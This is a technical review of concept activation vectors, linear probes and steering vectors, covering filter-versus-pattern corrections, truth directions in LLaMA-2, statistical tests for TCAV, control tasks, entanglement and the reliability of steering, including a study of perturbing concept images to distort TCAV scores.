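A filter can also be converted into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data. This method is now known as the Haufe transformation, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. In the two-unit example, mixing the two groups equally raises the variance of the first unit from 1 to 2, so the product is (2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8) = (1.36, 0). The second unit's weight becomes 0, and the result lies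 along the difference of means.

This work was visible in both neuroimaging and machine learning. The journal *NeuroImage* named the paper by Haufe and colleagues its best of 2014. Felix Biessmann, a co-author, had already presented the distinction to machine-learning researchers in December 2012, in his NIPS workshop talk *On the Interpretability of Linear Multivariate Neuroimaging Analyses*.

### The problem returns for image classifiers

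A CAV is a filter, because it consists of a classifier's weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, pointed this out and proposed a "pattern-CAV" to replace it. An ordinary CAV predicts the label from the activations. They predict each unit's activation from the label, which gives

*v* = covariance of activation and label / variance of label

With yes-or-no labels, this reduces to the difference of means. Suppose a fraction *p* of the examples have the concept, the labels are 1 and 0, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the means for examples with and without the concept. The covariance is then *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the variance of the label is *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing the first by the second leaves μ₊ − μ₋. In effect, Pahde and colleagues gave a justification for the method Martin had suggested in 2019.

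Pahde and colleagues also prove that correlated noise pulls the classifier's weights away from the concept, through the same minimisation as in the two-unit example. Scale causes a further error. If one unit's values are multiplied by 1,000, its entry in the difference of means also grows 1,000 times, as it should. But its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller, because the smaller weight now produces the same score. Rescaling the units before training reduces this error, but they say that people who compute CAVs often skip this step.

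To test the two kinds of CAV, the team altered images to add or remove a concept. They stamped times on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped the parts of computer-generated birds. For each image, they subtracted the activations without the concept from those with it, and treated the result as the true direction. The difference of means was closer to these directions than the support vector machine's CAV was, on all three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

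This illustrates the distinction well, but the comparison was likely to favour the difference of means, because averaging those true directions over many images gives a difference of means by definition. The result still shows that the tilt in the classifier's weights occurs in real networks as well as in two-dimensional examples.

Here the later researchers knew the earlier work. Pahde and colleagues cite Haufe and colleagues and say they follow the approach of *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2018), which had applied the decomposition to explanations of single images. Sven Dähne, who had worked with Haufe, and Been Kim, who was first author on the CAV paper, both co-wrote the 2018 paper. Kim was thus writing about filters and patterns at about the time she introduced the CAV method, which uses a filter as a direction.

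### The problem returns for language models

Marks and Tegmark arrived at the same correction by another route. They imagine a model that represents truth along one direction and some other feature along a second direction that isn't perpendicular to it. If the other feature varies in the data, logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce the interference, and so misses the truth direction. They point out that superposition may make such overlaps normal in large networks. Their alternative, mass-mean probing, starts with the difference of means, θ, and has two versions:

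- σ(θ·*x*), for inputs from a different dataset
- σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹*x*), for inputs like the training examples

Here *x* is an activation vector with the overall average subtracted, σ converts a score into a probability, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the pattern into a filter. In the two-unit example, it turns (2, 0) into (5.56, −4.44), which points along (1, −0.8). Marks and Tegmark note that this version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. They prove that it gives the same direction as logistic regression when data are unlimited and both groups have equal covariance.

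They then tested whether the directions change what a model says. The model read a claim about the meaning of a Spanish word and judged it true or false while they added or subtracted a direction at the positions they had identified. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model judged false claims true as confidently as it judged real true claims, or the reverse. With directions from statements about cities, the effects were:

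| Model | Change | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | False to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | True to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | False to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | True to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy did not reveal the large gap in the smaller model. The gap mostly disappears in the larger model.

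The classifier direction's weaker measured effect may also be partly due to a shorter shift, in addition to a worse direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. With this scaling, the more a direction tilts away from the difference of means, the shorter the shift. In the two-unit example, the difference of means has a length of 2 and the classifier's shift has a length of 1.56, which would shrink further as the angle between them approached 90 degrees.

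A large effect also doesn't show that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark computed another difference of means from nonfactual text, half of it ending in a likely word and half in an unlikely one. This direction detected truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet it moved the 13B model's verdicts by 0.70 towards true and 0.54 towards false. For the Spanish statements, truth and probability had a 0.95 correlation, so a direction for "likely text" could produce many of the same results as a direction for "true".

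Marks and Tegmark trained on contrasting statements to keep the direction from capturing features that only correlate with truth. For example, if a model represents how closely Beijing and China are associated, that feature predicts truth in plain statements about cities but falsehood in statements containing "not". Training on both should cancel it out. In the 13B model, adding the negated statements raised the false-to-true effect from 0.77 to 0.85. But combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, and they could not explain the drop.

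Marks and Tegmark cite Fisher's paper and the work on superposition, but not Haufe, Kim or Pahde. Pahde and colleagues, whose references extend to 2023, also cite the work on superposition, but neither Marks and Tegmark nor Zou and colleagues. Zou and colleagues cite Kim's CAV paper and mention the difference between cluster means as an alternative to their own method. By 2026, Wenkmann and Garreau were citing both Pahde and Zou as part of the literature on CAVs.

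Recent terminology still hides the connection. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes support vector machines and mass-mean probes as "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression as "statistics-based". However, the weights of support vector machines and logistic regression are both filters, and correlated noise tilts both. In the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) write that CAVs have seen little use on language models. This applies more to the name than to the procedure, because the survey also lists a supervised linear probe as one of the two usual ways to compute a reading vector, and the weights of such a probe are a CAV.

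### Choosing a recipe for detection or intervention

A trained classifier is the best choice for detecting whether a concept is present, as long as new inputs resemble the training examples. Pahde and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. For example, a concept bottleneck can be added to an already trained network by converting the network's activations into concept scores and training a second classifier on those scores.

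The advantage depends on the noise staying the same. Suppose the covariance in the two-unit example changes from 0.8 to −0.8 in new data. The classifier's weights now amplify the noise they used to cancel, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 72%, while the accuracy of the difference of means stays at 84%. This is a reason to leave out the covariance correction on unfamiliar data, as Marks and Tegmark did. On datasets the probes had not seen, their uncorrected difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B models, but less accurate in the 7B model.

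Reading vectors are most attractive when labels are scarce. Zou and colleagues derived truthfulness directions from sets of 50, 5 and 6 examples and used them to pick answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Accuracy averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2 was between 56.8% and 60.7%, compared with 32.3% when they scored answers by the model's probabilities. They still needed some labelled examples to choose the direction's sign and the layer. Their baseline was the model's own output, so the results are little evidence of how a classifier or a difference of means would have done with the same examples.

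The difference of means is also faster to compute than the usual CAV, by a factor of 46.4 on average in a 2025 measurement by Schmalwasser and colleagues that Wenkmann and Garreau cite. But its variance doesn't fall any faster as the number of random counterexamples, *N*, grows. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* for logistic regression, support vector machines and the difference of means.

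For intervention, most of the evidence supports the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues retrained image classifiers to stop relying on the timestamps by penalising sensitivity along the CAV. In VGG16, the share of the explanation that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% when they computed the CAV as the difference of means. When they used any of four linear classifiers instead, it never fell below 54%. In ResNet-18, another image classifier, the difference of means raised accuracy on stamped images from 54% to 73%, while the best linear classifier reached 60%. However, the difference of means also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, while the linear classifiers kept it at 82% or more.

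Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared directions for steering three language models. With Gemma-2-9B, the difference of means scored higher than the reading vector on all four benchmarks, which covered truthfulness, personality, emotion and a varied set of concepts. On personality and emotion, it scored higher with all three models, though the smallest difference was 78.9 to 78.4 out of 100.

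They computed their reading vector slightly differently from Zou and colleagues, subtracting the average of the contrast class from each concept example instead of subtracting one member of each pair from the other. This lost any benefit of matched pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how a reading vector from well-matched pairs would perform.

Xenos and colleagues also found a serious weakness in differences of means. They average out noise unrelated to the label, but they keep anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. For ten concepts, the researchers compared examples on a natural mix of topics with a set in which about 90% came from one group of topics. They computed each concept's direction by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from that concept's mean. With the skewed examples, the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for the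 topic itself, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction by hand raised the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing which topic is overrepresented. Their own method keeps only the part of the difference that lies along directions in which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. It scored 0.543 without topic labels, but it needs examples of the other concepts.

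## Checking that a direction is not an artefact of the examples

Any two sets of examples produce a direction, even sets chosen at random. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and a researcher has 30 pictures of stripes and 30 random pictures. A linear classifier has 1,000 weights and an offset to adjust but only 60 labels to match. Matching them means solving 60 equations in 1,001 unknowns, which is almost always possible, whatever the labels. The classifier could therefore almost certainly separate the same pictures perfectly if they were divided into two groups at random, so perfect accuracy on the training examples is no evidence that the layer represents stripes.

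Testing the classifier on new pictures helps. Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of their CAVs on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. With 60 pictures, that means 45 for training and 15 for testing, and a classifier that guesses at random will get at least 11 of the 15 right about 6% of the time. Testing on held-out pictures also can't reveal a feature that the concept pictures share by accident, such as the suits in the pictures of CEOs, because the held-out pictures share it too.

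### Retraining against many random sets

Kim and colleagues' main safeguard applies to the TCAV score, which measures how a concept affects a class. For each image in the class, they calculate whether the class output would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly along the CAV. The score is the share of images for which it would rise, so 0.5 means no consistent effect.

A single score can be misleading, most obviously when everything between the layer and the class output is linear. The output is then *u*·*a* plus a constant, where *a* is the activation vector and *u* is a fixed list of weights. Moving along a CAV *v* changes the output at the rate *u*·*v*, which is the same for every image. The score is the fraction of images for which this rate is positive, so it must be either 0 or 1, as Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. A CAV made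 from random pictures therefore has an even chance of scoring 1.

Kim and colleagues typically train 500 CAVs per concept, using the same concept pictures each time but a new set of random ones. They then run a two-sided t-test to see whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. A Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses halves the significance threshold, from the usual 5% to 2.5%. In the linear case, a concept then passes if its average score is below about 0.45 or above about 0.55. The test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" had scored highly for zebras in one layer of the network.

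However, the test is much too easy to pass because all 500 runs share the same concept pictures. Suppose the output is linear again and the CAV is a difference of means. A run then scores 1 whenever the concept pictures have a higher average class output than that run's random pictures. Now suppose the "concept" is itself 30 random pictures, whose average stays the same in all 500 runs. If that average is higher than 70% of random sets' averages, about 70% of the runs score 1, and the mean of 0.7 is far outside the range the test attributes to chance. The average is equally likely to land at any percentile, and only those between about the 45th and the 55th fail, so about 90% of meaningless concepts pass. With 5,000 runs, about 97% would pass, because more runs make it easier to detect small differences from the average random set, and almost any 30 pictures differ from it a little. *α-TCAV*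 (2026) formalises the underlying point by treating the CAV as a random vector that depends on which concept examples and counterexamples are sampled.

Some researchers compare the concept's scores with those of a control group instead of with 0.5. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes how they train CAVs on pairs of random sets and compare the two groups of scores, again with a two-sided t-test. This doesn't solve the problem if the control runs draw two new sets each time while the concept's runs keep one set fixed. In the linear example, with 500 runs in each group, more than 85% of meaningless concepts would still pass.

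### A stricter test

A sounder approach is to run the same procedure on many meaningless concepts and see how unusual the real concept's score is among theirs. Pfau and colleagues do something similar with a permutation test. They shuffle the concept labels across images, train a direction on the shuffled labels, and repeat this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled directions that score at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. They also compute the score differently, moving the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and recording whether the class probability rises, instead of relying on the slope at the starting point.

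The rate of false positives was estimated using pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as textures and the class "great white shark". The table shows how often each combination of test and score found an effect for that pair, before correction for the number of tests.

| Comparison | TCAV's score | Score from a fixed step |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Random directions | 80% | 40% |
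| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

Changing the test or the score alone left many false positives. With both changes and a correction for multiple tests, the rate fell to 0%, while TCAV's own procedure stayed at 100%. Nobody knows, though, whether the network really ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of these "false" positives may be true. Pfau and colleagues considered using an untrained network, where the right answer is known, but CAVs are often less accurate there and the result might not carry over to trained networks. (Researchers later tried the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders, by training them on networks with random weights.)

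The permutation test has the opposite weakness in the linear case. Every shuffled direction scores 0 or 1, as the real one does, so all are equally extreme and the p-value is always 1. Close to the output, a researcher needs a measure that accounts for the size of the effect as well as its sign.

### Control tasks for language probes

Researchers who probed language models had a related worry, which was that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself and get the credit for information that the model doesn't have. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second, meaningless task. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the whole text accordingly. If "walk" becomes an adjective, it is an adjective everywhere. A probe can do well on new text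 only by memorising the label of each word. Its selectivity is

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that gets 94% of the real labels and 74% of the random ones right has a selectivity of 20 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and multilayer probes predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy, but the linear probes were more selective. Multilayer probes were more accurate on the more complex task of predicting grammatical links between words. Redesigning them could make them more selective with only a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, often did not increase their selectivity.

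Kim and colleagues used random image sets, a deliberately meaningless concept, as a baseline for a direction's effect on the output. Hewitt and Liang's meaningless concept was a set of random word labels, which gave them a baseline for how much a probe can learn on its own.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task as unlike natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong answer. A probe based on prompts reached 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control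 tasks assume a representation can't contain information about random labels, but a representation that identifies the word lets a probe look up its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how short an encoding of the labels can be, given the representations. Memorising a label makes the encoding longer, so there is no need to tune the probe for selectivity.

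Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for parts of speech in the original way, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, since shuffling them across positions would not detect this shortcut. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263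 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### What else the examples have in common

A direction can pass all these tests and still be labelled with the wrong concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same models with different collections of labelled images and got very different explanations. Wenkmann and Garreau, summarising this work, add that CAVs learned from different collections can have low cosine similarity, even for the same concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder for a classifier to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, and recommended using only concepts that are easy to learn.

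The counterexamples matter as much as the concept examples. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma and computed CAVs for features that doctors look for in skin lesions, using 70 images per concept. The classifiers for these features reached only 50–65% accuracy with random counterexamples, but 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. Confounders, such as a ruler in the picture, were much easier to learn, with accuracies of 80–90%.

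The same team studied entanglement, in which a CAV for one concept also represents another, using synthetic images of simple shapes whose colour, shape and texture they controlled. When every combination was equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, a small similarity appeared. When every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle, the two CAVs became almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for colours that couldn't occur together had negative similarity, so the direction for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

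Entanglement changed the TCAV scores too. For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" scored highly in the first version, but "red" did too in the second. Nicolson and colleagues call the score for "red" misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably wasn't using colour. This argument isn't conclusive, because everything red in that version was a triangle, so red could have raised the network's confidence without causing any mistakes.

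Language-model researchers encountered entanglement again in 2023, when Marks and Tegmark studied directions for truth and likely text, and in 2026, when Xenos and colleagues studied overrepresented topics. Both groups found the problem by computing a direction for the suspected confounder. The similarity charts that Nicolson and colleagues recommend serve the same purpose.

### Layers and positions

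A researcher who computes a CAV in one layer usually wants to draw a conclusion about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues examined when that is justified. Let *f* be the function that turns the activations of one layer into those of a later one. Two concept vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent if, for every activation vector *a*,

*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

"Explaining Explainability" proves that adding a concept activation vector (CAV) *v*₁ in one layer can always have the same effect as adding *v*₂ in a later layer only if *f*, the function the network computes between those layers, is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with every step of *v*₁. This is very unlikely in a real network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, even the best *v*₂ that an optimiser could find for "striped" did not match *v*₁ exactly. Ordinary CAVs matched less well than this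 *v*₂ but better than random ones. The paper suggests that CAVs in different layers represent different aspects of the same concept.

Different layers can therefore support opposite conclusions. In the synthetic data, classifiers for shapes had over 93% accuracy in every layer, yet the score for "cross" on one class suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to favour "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but to have no effect in earlier ones. To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues counted how many had scores above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly, so a three-to-one split gives 0.5. The mean was 0.841 for the synthetic data and 0.868 for ResNet-50. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the scores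 for the synthetic data and 14% for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image, because flattening a convolutional layer gives each position its own weights. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with the concept only on the left, the CAV's large weights were also on the left. They then used such CAVs to test the network. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left scored highly, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than random.

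In language models, the corresponding choices are the layer and the token. Choosing the layer that works best is reasonable for steering, but it doesn't show that other layers would support the same conclusion. The best of many layers will also look better than it is unless the researcher tests it on new data.

### Variation between runs

Different random counterexamples give different CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a TCAV score could be 0.7 in one run, suggesting that a concept favours the class, and 0.5 in the next, suggesting that it has no effect. Larger random sets make the direction more stable, as their proof of the 1/*N* rule implies. To their surprise, larger sets often did not do the same for the TCAV score. They varied the number of random examples from 10 to 300 and trained 50 CAVs at each size. In most settings, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant or stopped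 falling.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the score's instability to images whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. Suppose that, of 100 zebra images, 60 respond positively to a CAV, 20 negatively and 20 hardly at all. If the last 20 change sign together from run to run, the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8, however small the change in the CAV. Averaging over *s* independent runs divides the variance of the score by *s*. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random examples into many runs with modest sets for a stable score, but using large sets for a stable direction. They found similar patterns in a BERT sentiment classifier and in SmolLM2, a small language model, so the problem isn't specific to images. But averaging can't correct a biased set of concept examples, because the bias is the same in every run.

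### Tampering with the concept examples

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, exploited this weakness by changing the concept pictures by at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, or about 3%. To hide the importance of stripes for zebras, they averaged the activations of 1,000 unrelated images and adjusted each of 40 striped pictures so that its activations moved towards that average. To make an irrelevant concept look important, they moved its pictures' activations towards the average for a relevant concept. For example, pictures of corgis adjusted towards honeycomb textures gave high scores for the class "honeycomb".

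The effects of altering the concept pictures remained when the analysis was repeated with 70 separate sets of 50 random images. Retraining doesn't protect against this attack, since every run uses the same altered pictures. The attack also worked on networks the attacker hadn't used. Striped pictures altered to fool an analysis of InceptionV1 made two other networks, MobileNetV2 and a Vision Transformer, appear insensitive to stripes. The attack's strength varied, and in one layer it barely lowered the score of "scaly" for green snakes.

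### Predicting when a steering vector will fail

Steering brought a new version of the problem, because a vector can work on average but fail on many individual inputs. Tan and colleagues showed this for language models in 2024. They found that some behaviours were much easier to steer than others and that steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes in the examples used to compute the vectors.

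Braun used 36 of the same datasets and the same model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each dataset has 1,000 questions about one behaviour, with two possible answers. For example, a question testing for short-sightedness might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. He ran each training question twice, once with each answer filled in, and subtracted one activation vector from the other. The steering vector is the average of 250 of these differences. He then added it to the model's activations on 500 other questions and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved, and how often it moved the wrong way.

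Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. One is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector, which is their mean. Suppose a dataset has two pairs, with differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The steering vector is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) give the same steering vector, but their similarity to it is only 0.45. The vector describes the second dataset poorly, but this is visible only in the individual pairs. TCAV's test misses this variation because it resamples the counterexamples but not the concept examples.

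The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. The groups can overlap along this vector even when a linear classifier separates them well, as in the earlier two-unit example.

Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt for each behaviour. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This is the language-model counterpart of the dependence on examples that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2022, but the consequence is milder. Having several different vectors is acceptable if the aim is only to change behaviour, though it is incompatible with a claim to have found the only direction for a behaviour.

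He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The results fit this explanation, but low agreement could also mean that a dataset mixes several behaviours under one name, in which case better examples would help. The evidence is also limited to one model and two-choice questions.

### Checks in use and checks still missing

Retraining against several random sets is now a normal part of TCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau still describe the t-test as its final step in 2026, although Pfau and colleagues showed the weakness of that test in 2021, so the permutation test evidently hasn't replaced it. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed image research that used CAVs and listed six papers that could have benefited from checking consistency across layers, nine from checking entanglement and eight from checking dependence on position. The critique by Ramaswamy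 and colleagues is on all three lists.

Control tasks are well established for probes in language-model research, and separate test questions are a basic part of Braun's and Tan's work on steering. Tampering with the examples seems to have received less attention. Braun's study, for instance, covers varied prompts but not maliciously altered ones, although altering the examples will shift a vector that averages over them.

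A researcher who has computed a direction from labelled examples can check it as follows:

1. Measure accuracy on held-out examples, and report how many there were.
2. Put shuffled labels or random "concepts" through the entire procedure, and compare the final scores.
3. Design a control for the likeliest shortcut, such as word identity, position or topic.
4. Recompute the direction with examples and counterexamples from another trustworthy source.
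5. Compare it with directions for related concepts and suspected confounders.
6. Repeat the analysis in several layers, and correct for the number of tests.
7. Before steering, check how well the individual pairs agree. Afterwards, report how many inputs moved the wrong way.

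## Testing whether the model uses the concept, and steering with it

A probe can detect a concept in a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use that concept. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-Next, a language model that also accepts images and processes each one as a series of tokens. Linear probes on the average activation of the image tokens identified which of 1,000 kinds of object a picture showed. They worked throughout the model, about as well as classifiers built on specialised image models. But setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. By that point, the model had apparently copied the information it needed into the text tokens. The coherence score mainly reflects whether the text is well formed, so a fluent description of the wrong object could still score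 well. However, altering the image tokens in later layers also had less effect on what the model described, which supports the explanation that the information had already been copied.

### Sensitivity to a concept

To find out whether a network uses a concept, a researcher has to change how strongly the concept is present in the activations and see what happens to the output. TCAV does this with an infinitely small change. Let *a* be the activation vector for an image, *v* a CAV of length 1, and *h*(*a*) the network's output for a class such as "zebra", before the last step that turns outputs into probabilities. Kim and colleagues define the class's conceptual sensitivity for that image as a directional derivative:

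*S* = limit of [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇*h*(*a*)·*v*

The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the output changes as each unit's activation increases. If the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is their dot product, 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations by 0.01 along *v* raises the output by about 0.004. Many saliency maps also use derivatives, but with respect to single pixels.

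The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with *S* > 0, so it depends only on the sign of each *S*. Suppose four zebra pictures have sensitivities to "striped" of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and −1.5. The score is 0.75, although the average sensitivity is slightly negative. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could account for the sizes.

On two widely used image classifiers, the scores mostly agreed with common sense. "Red" mattered for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Other scores revealed biases, such as the relevance of "female" to the class "apron". The medical model grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 scored fairly high for grade 1, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight.

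### A test with captions

Common sense is a weak standard, because a network can use a concept for reasons nobody expects. Kim and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which they could estimate the right answer. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of each. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, the caption always named the object. At 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of pictures.

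A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. The team estimated which by testing each network on pictures without captions. A network that remained accurate had presumably learned to use the picture. They also computed a CAV for the picture and another for the caption, using examples in which they had shuffled all the other pixels.

The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the score for the picture.

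This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different sources of information, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish similar concepts, such as "striped" and "dotted". Accuracy without captions is also an imperfect estimate of how much a network uses the caption, because a network that can classify the picture on its own might still give the caption a lot of weight when both are available.

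The team then asked 50 people to judge the same thing from saliency maps, rating how important the picture and the caption seemed to the network. Each person saw maps made by two methods for one network, which had been trained with either correct or entirely random captions. They rated the more important of the two higher only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

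The result is strong evidence against using those maps for this purpose, but it doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV. The researchers interpreted the TCAV scores themselves and never showed them to the participants.

### From a tiny step to a large one

Steering also moves the activations along a direction, but by an amount large enough to change what the model produces. The researcher replaces *a* with

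*a* + α*v*

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number α is the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. The output is now *h*(*a* + α*v*), and its slope at α = 0 is, by definition, the conceptual sensitivity. For a small enough α, steering should therefore change the output by about α*S*.

At larger steering strengths, the slope can be a poor predictor of steering's effect. In the table, *z* is the score along the direction, and each row assumes a simple rule for how the later layers turn *z* into an output. Steering adds 3 to *z*.

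| Output | Starting *z* | Slope | Change predicted from the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, *z* − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| min(*z*, 1) | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 2*z* − *z*² | 0 | 2 | 6 | −3 |

In the first row, the output responds only when *z* passes 1, so TCAV would find no sensitivity even though steering has a clear effect. In the second row, the output is almost at its maximum, so it changes very little despite the steep slope. In the last row, the output rises and then falls, so a large step has the opposite effect from a small one.

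TCAV and steering can disagree without either being wrong. TCAV's slope describes how the network responds to inputs close to the ones it received, while a large steering step shows what the network can do with a direction, possibly with activations that no real input produces. The fixed-step score that Pfau and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2021 was already a small steering experiment.

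*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for how steering strength affects a language model. It treats the model as having a degree of belief in a concept, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for the concept divided by the probability against it. Examples in the prompt add evidence to the log-odds, and steering adds an amount proportional to its strength.

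Suppose the log-odds of a positive review start at −6, a probability of 0.2%, and each unit of steering strength adds 1 to them. The probability is then 1.8% at strength 2, 12% at 4, 50% at 6 and 88% at 8. Someone who tried only the lower strengths might conclude that the direction did nothing. Extrapolating from the slope of the probability at strength zero would be just as misleading, since it predicts 1.7% at strength 6.

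Examples in the prompt can shift the log-odds in the same way. If they raise the log-odds from −6 to −2, steering with a strength of 4 then raises the probability from 12% to 88%. Without the examples, steering with the same vector and strength raises it from 0.2% to 12%.

On five sets of questions with two possible answers, this rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out when fitting it. If the rule holds, the effect of steering on the log-odds is a straight line, so measuring the slope in log-odds avoids the problem. TCAV already comes close to this by using the model's output before it is converted to a probability. But the rule concerns a choice between two answers, and steering can also make long texts less fluent or make the model stop following the instructions.

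### From generated pictures to steered text

Before TCAV, researchers were already moving along concept directions to change a model's output. A generative image model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. An attribute vector is a direction in the space of latent vectors. Adding the "smiling" vector to a face's latent vector, for example, should produce a similar face with a smile. Kim and colleagues cite two 2017 studies on concepts in generative models, one by Engel, Hoffman and Roberts. They also cite earlier work on word embeddings, which produced the well-known result that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

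The TCAV paper describes its method as an extension of this idea that computes derivatives along the learned directions. This suits a classifier, which produces class outputs rather than an altered picture. Language models produce text, so researchers could go back to taking larger steps along a direction and reading the result. The sentiment neuron of 2017 was an early case, since fixing its value controlled whether the model wrote positive or negative reviews.

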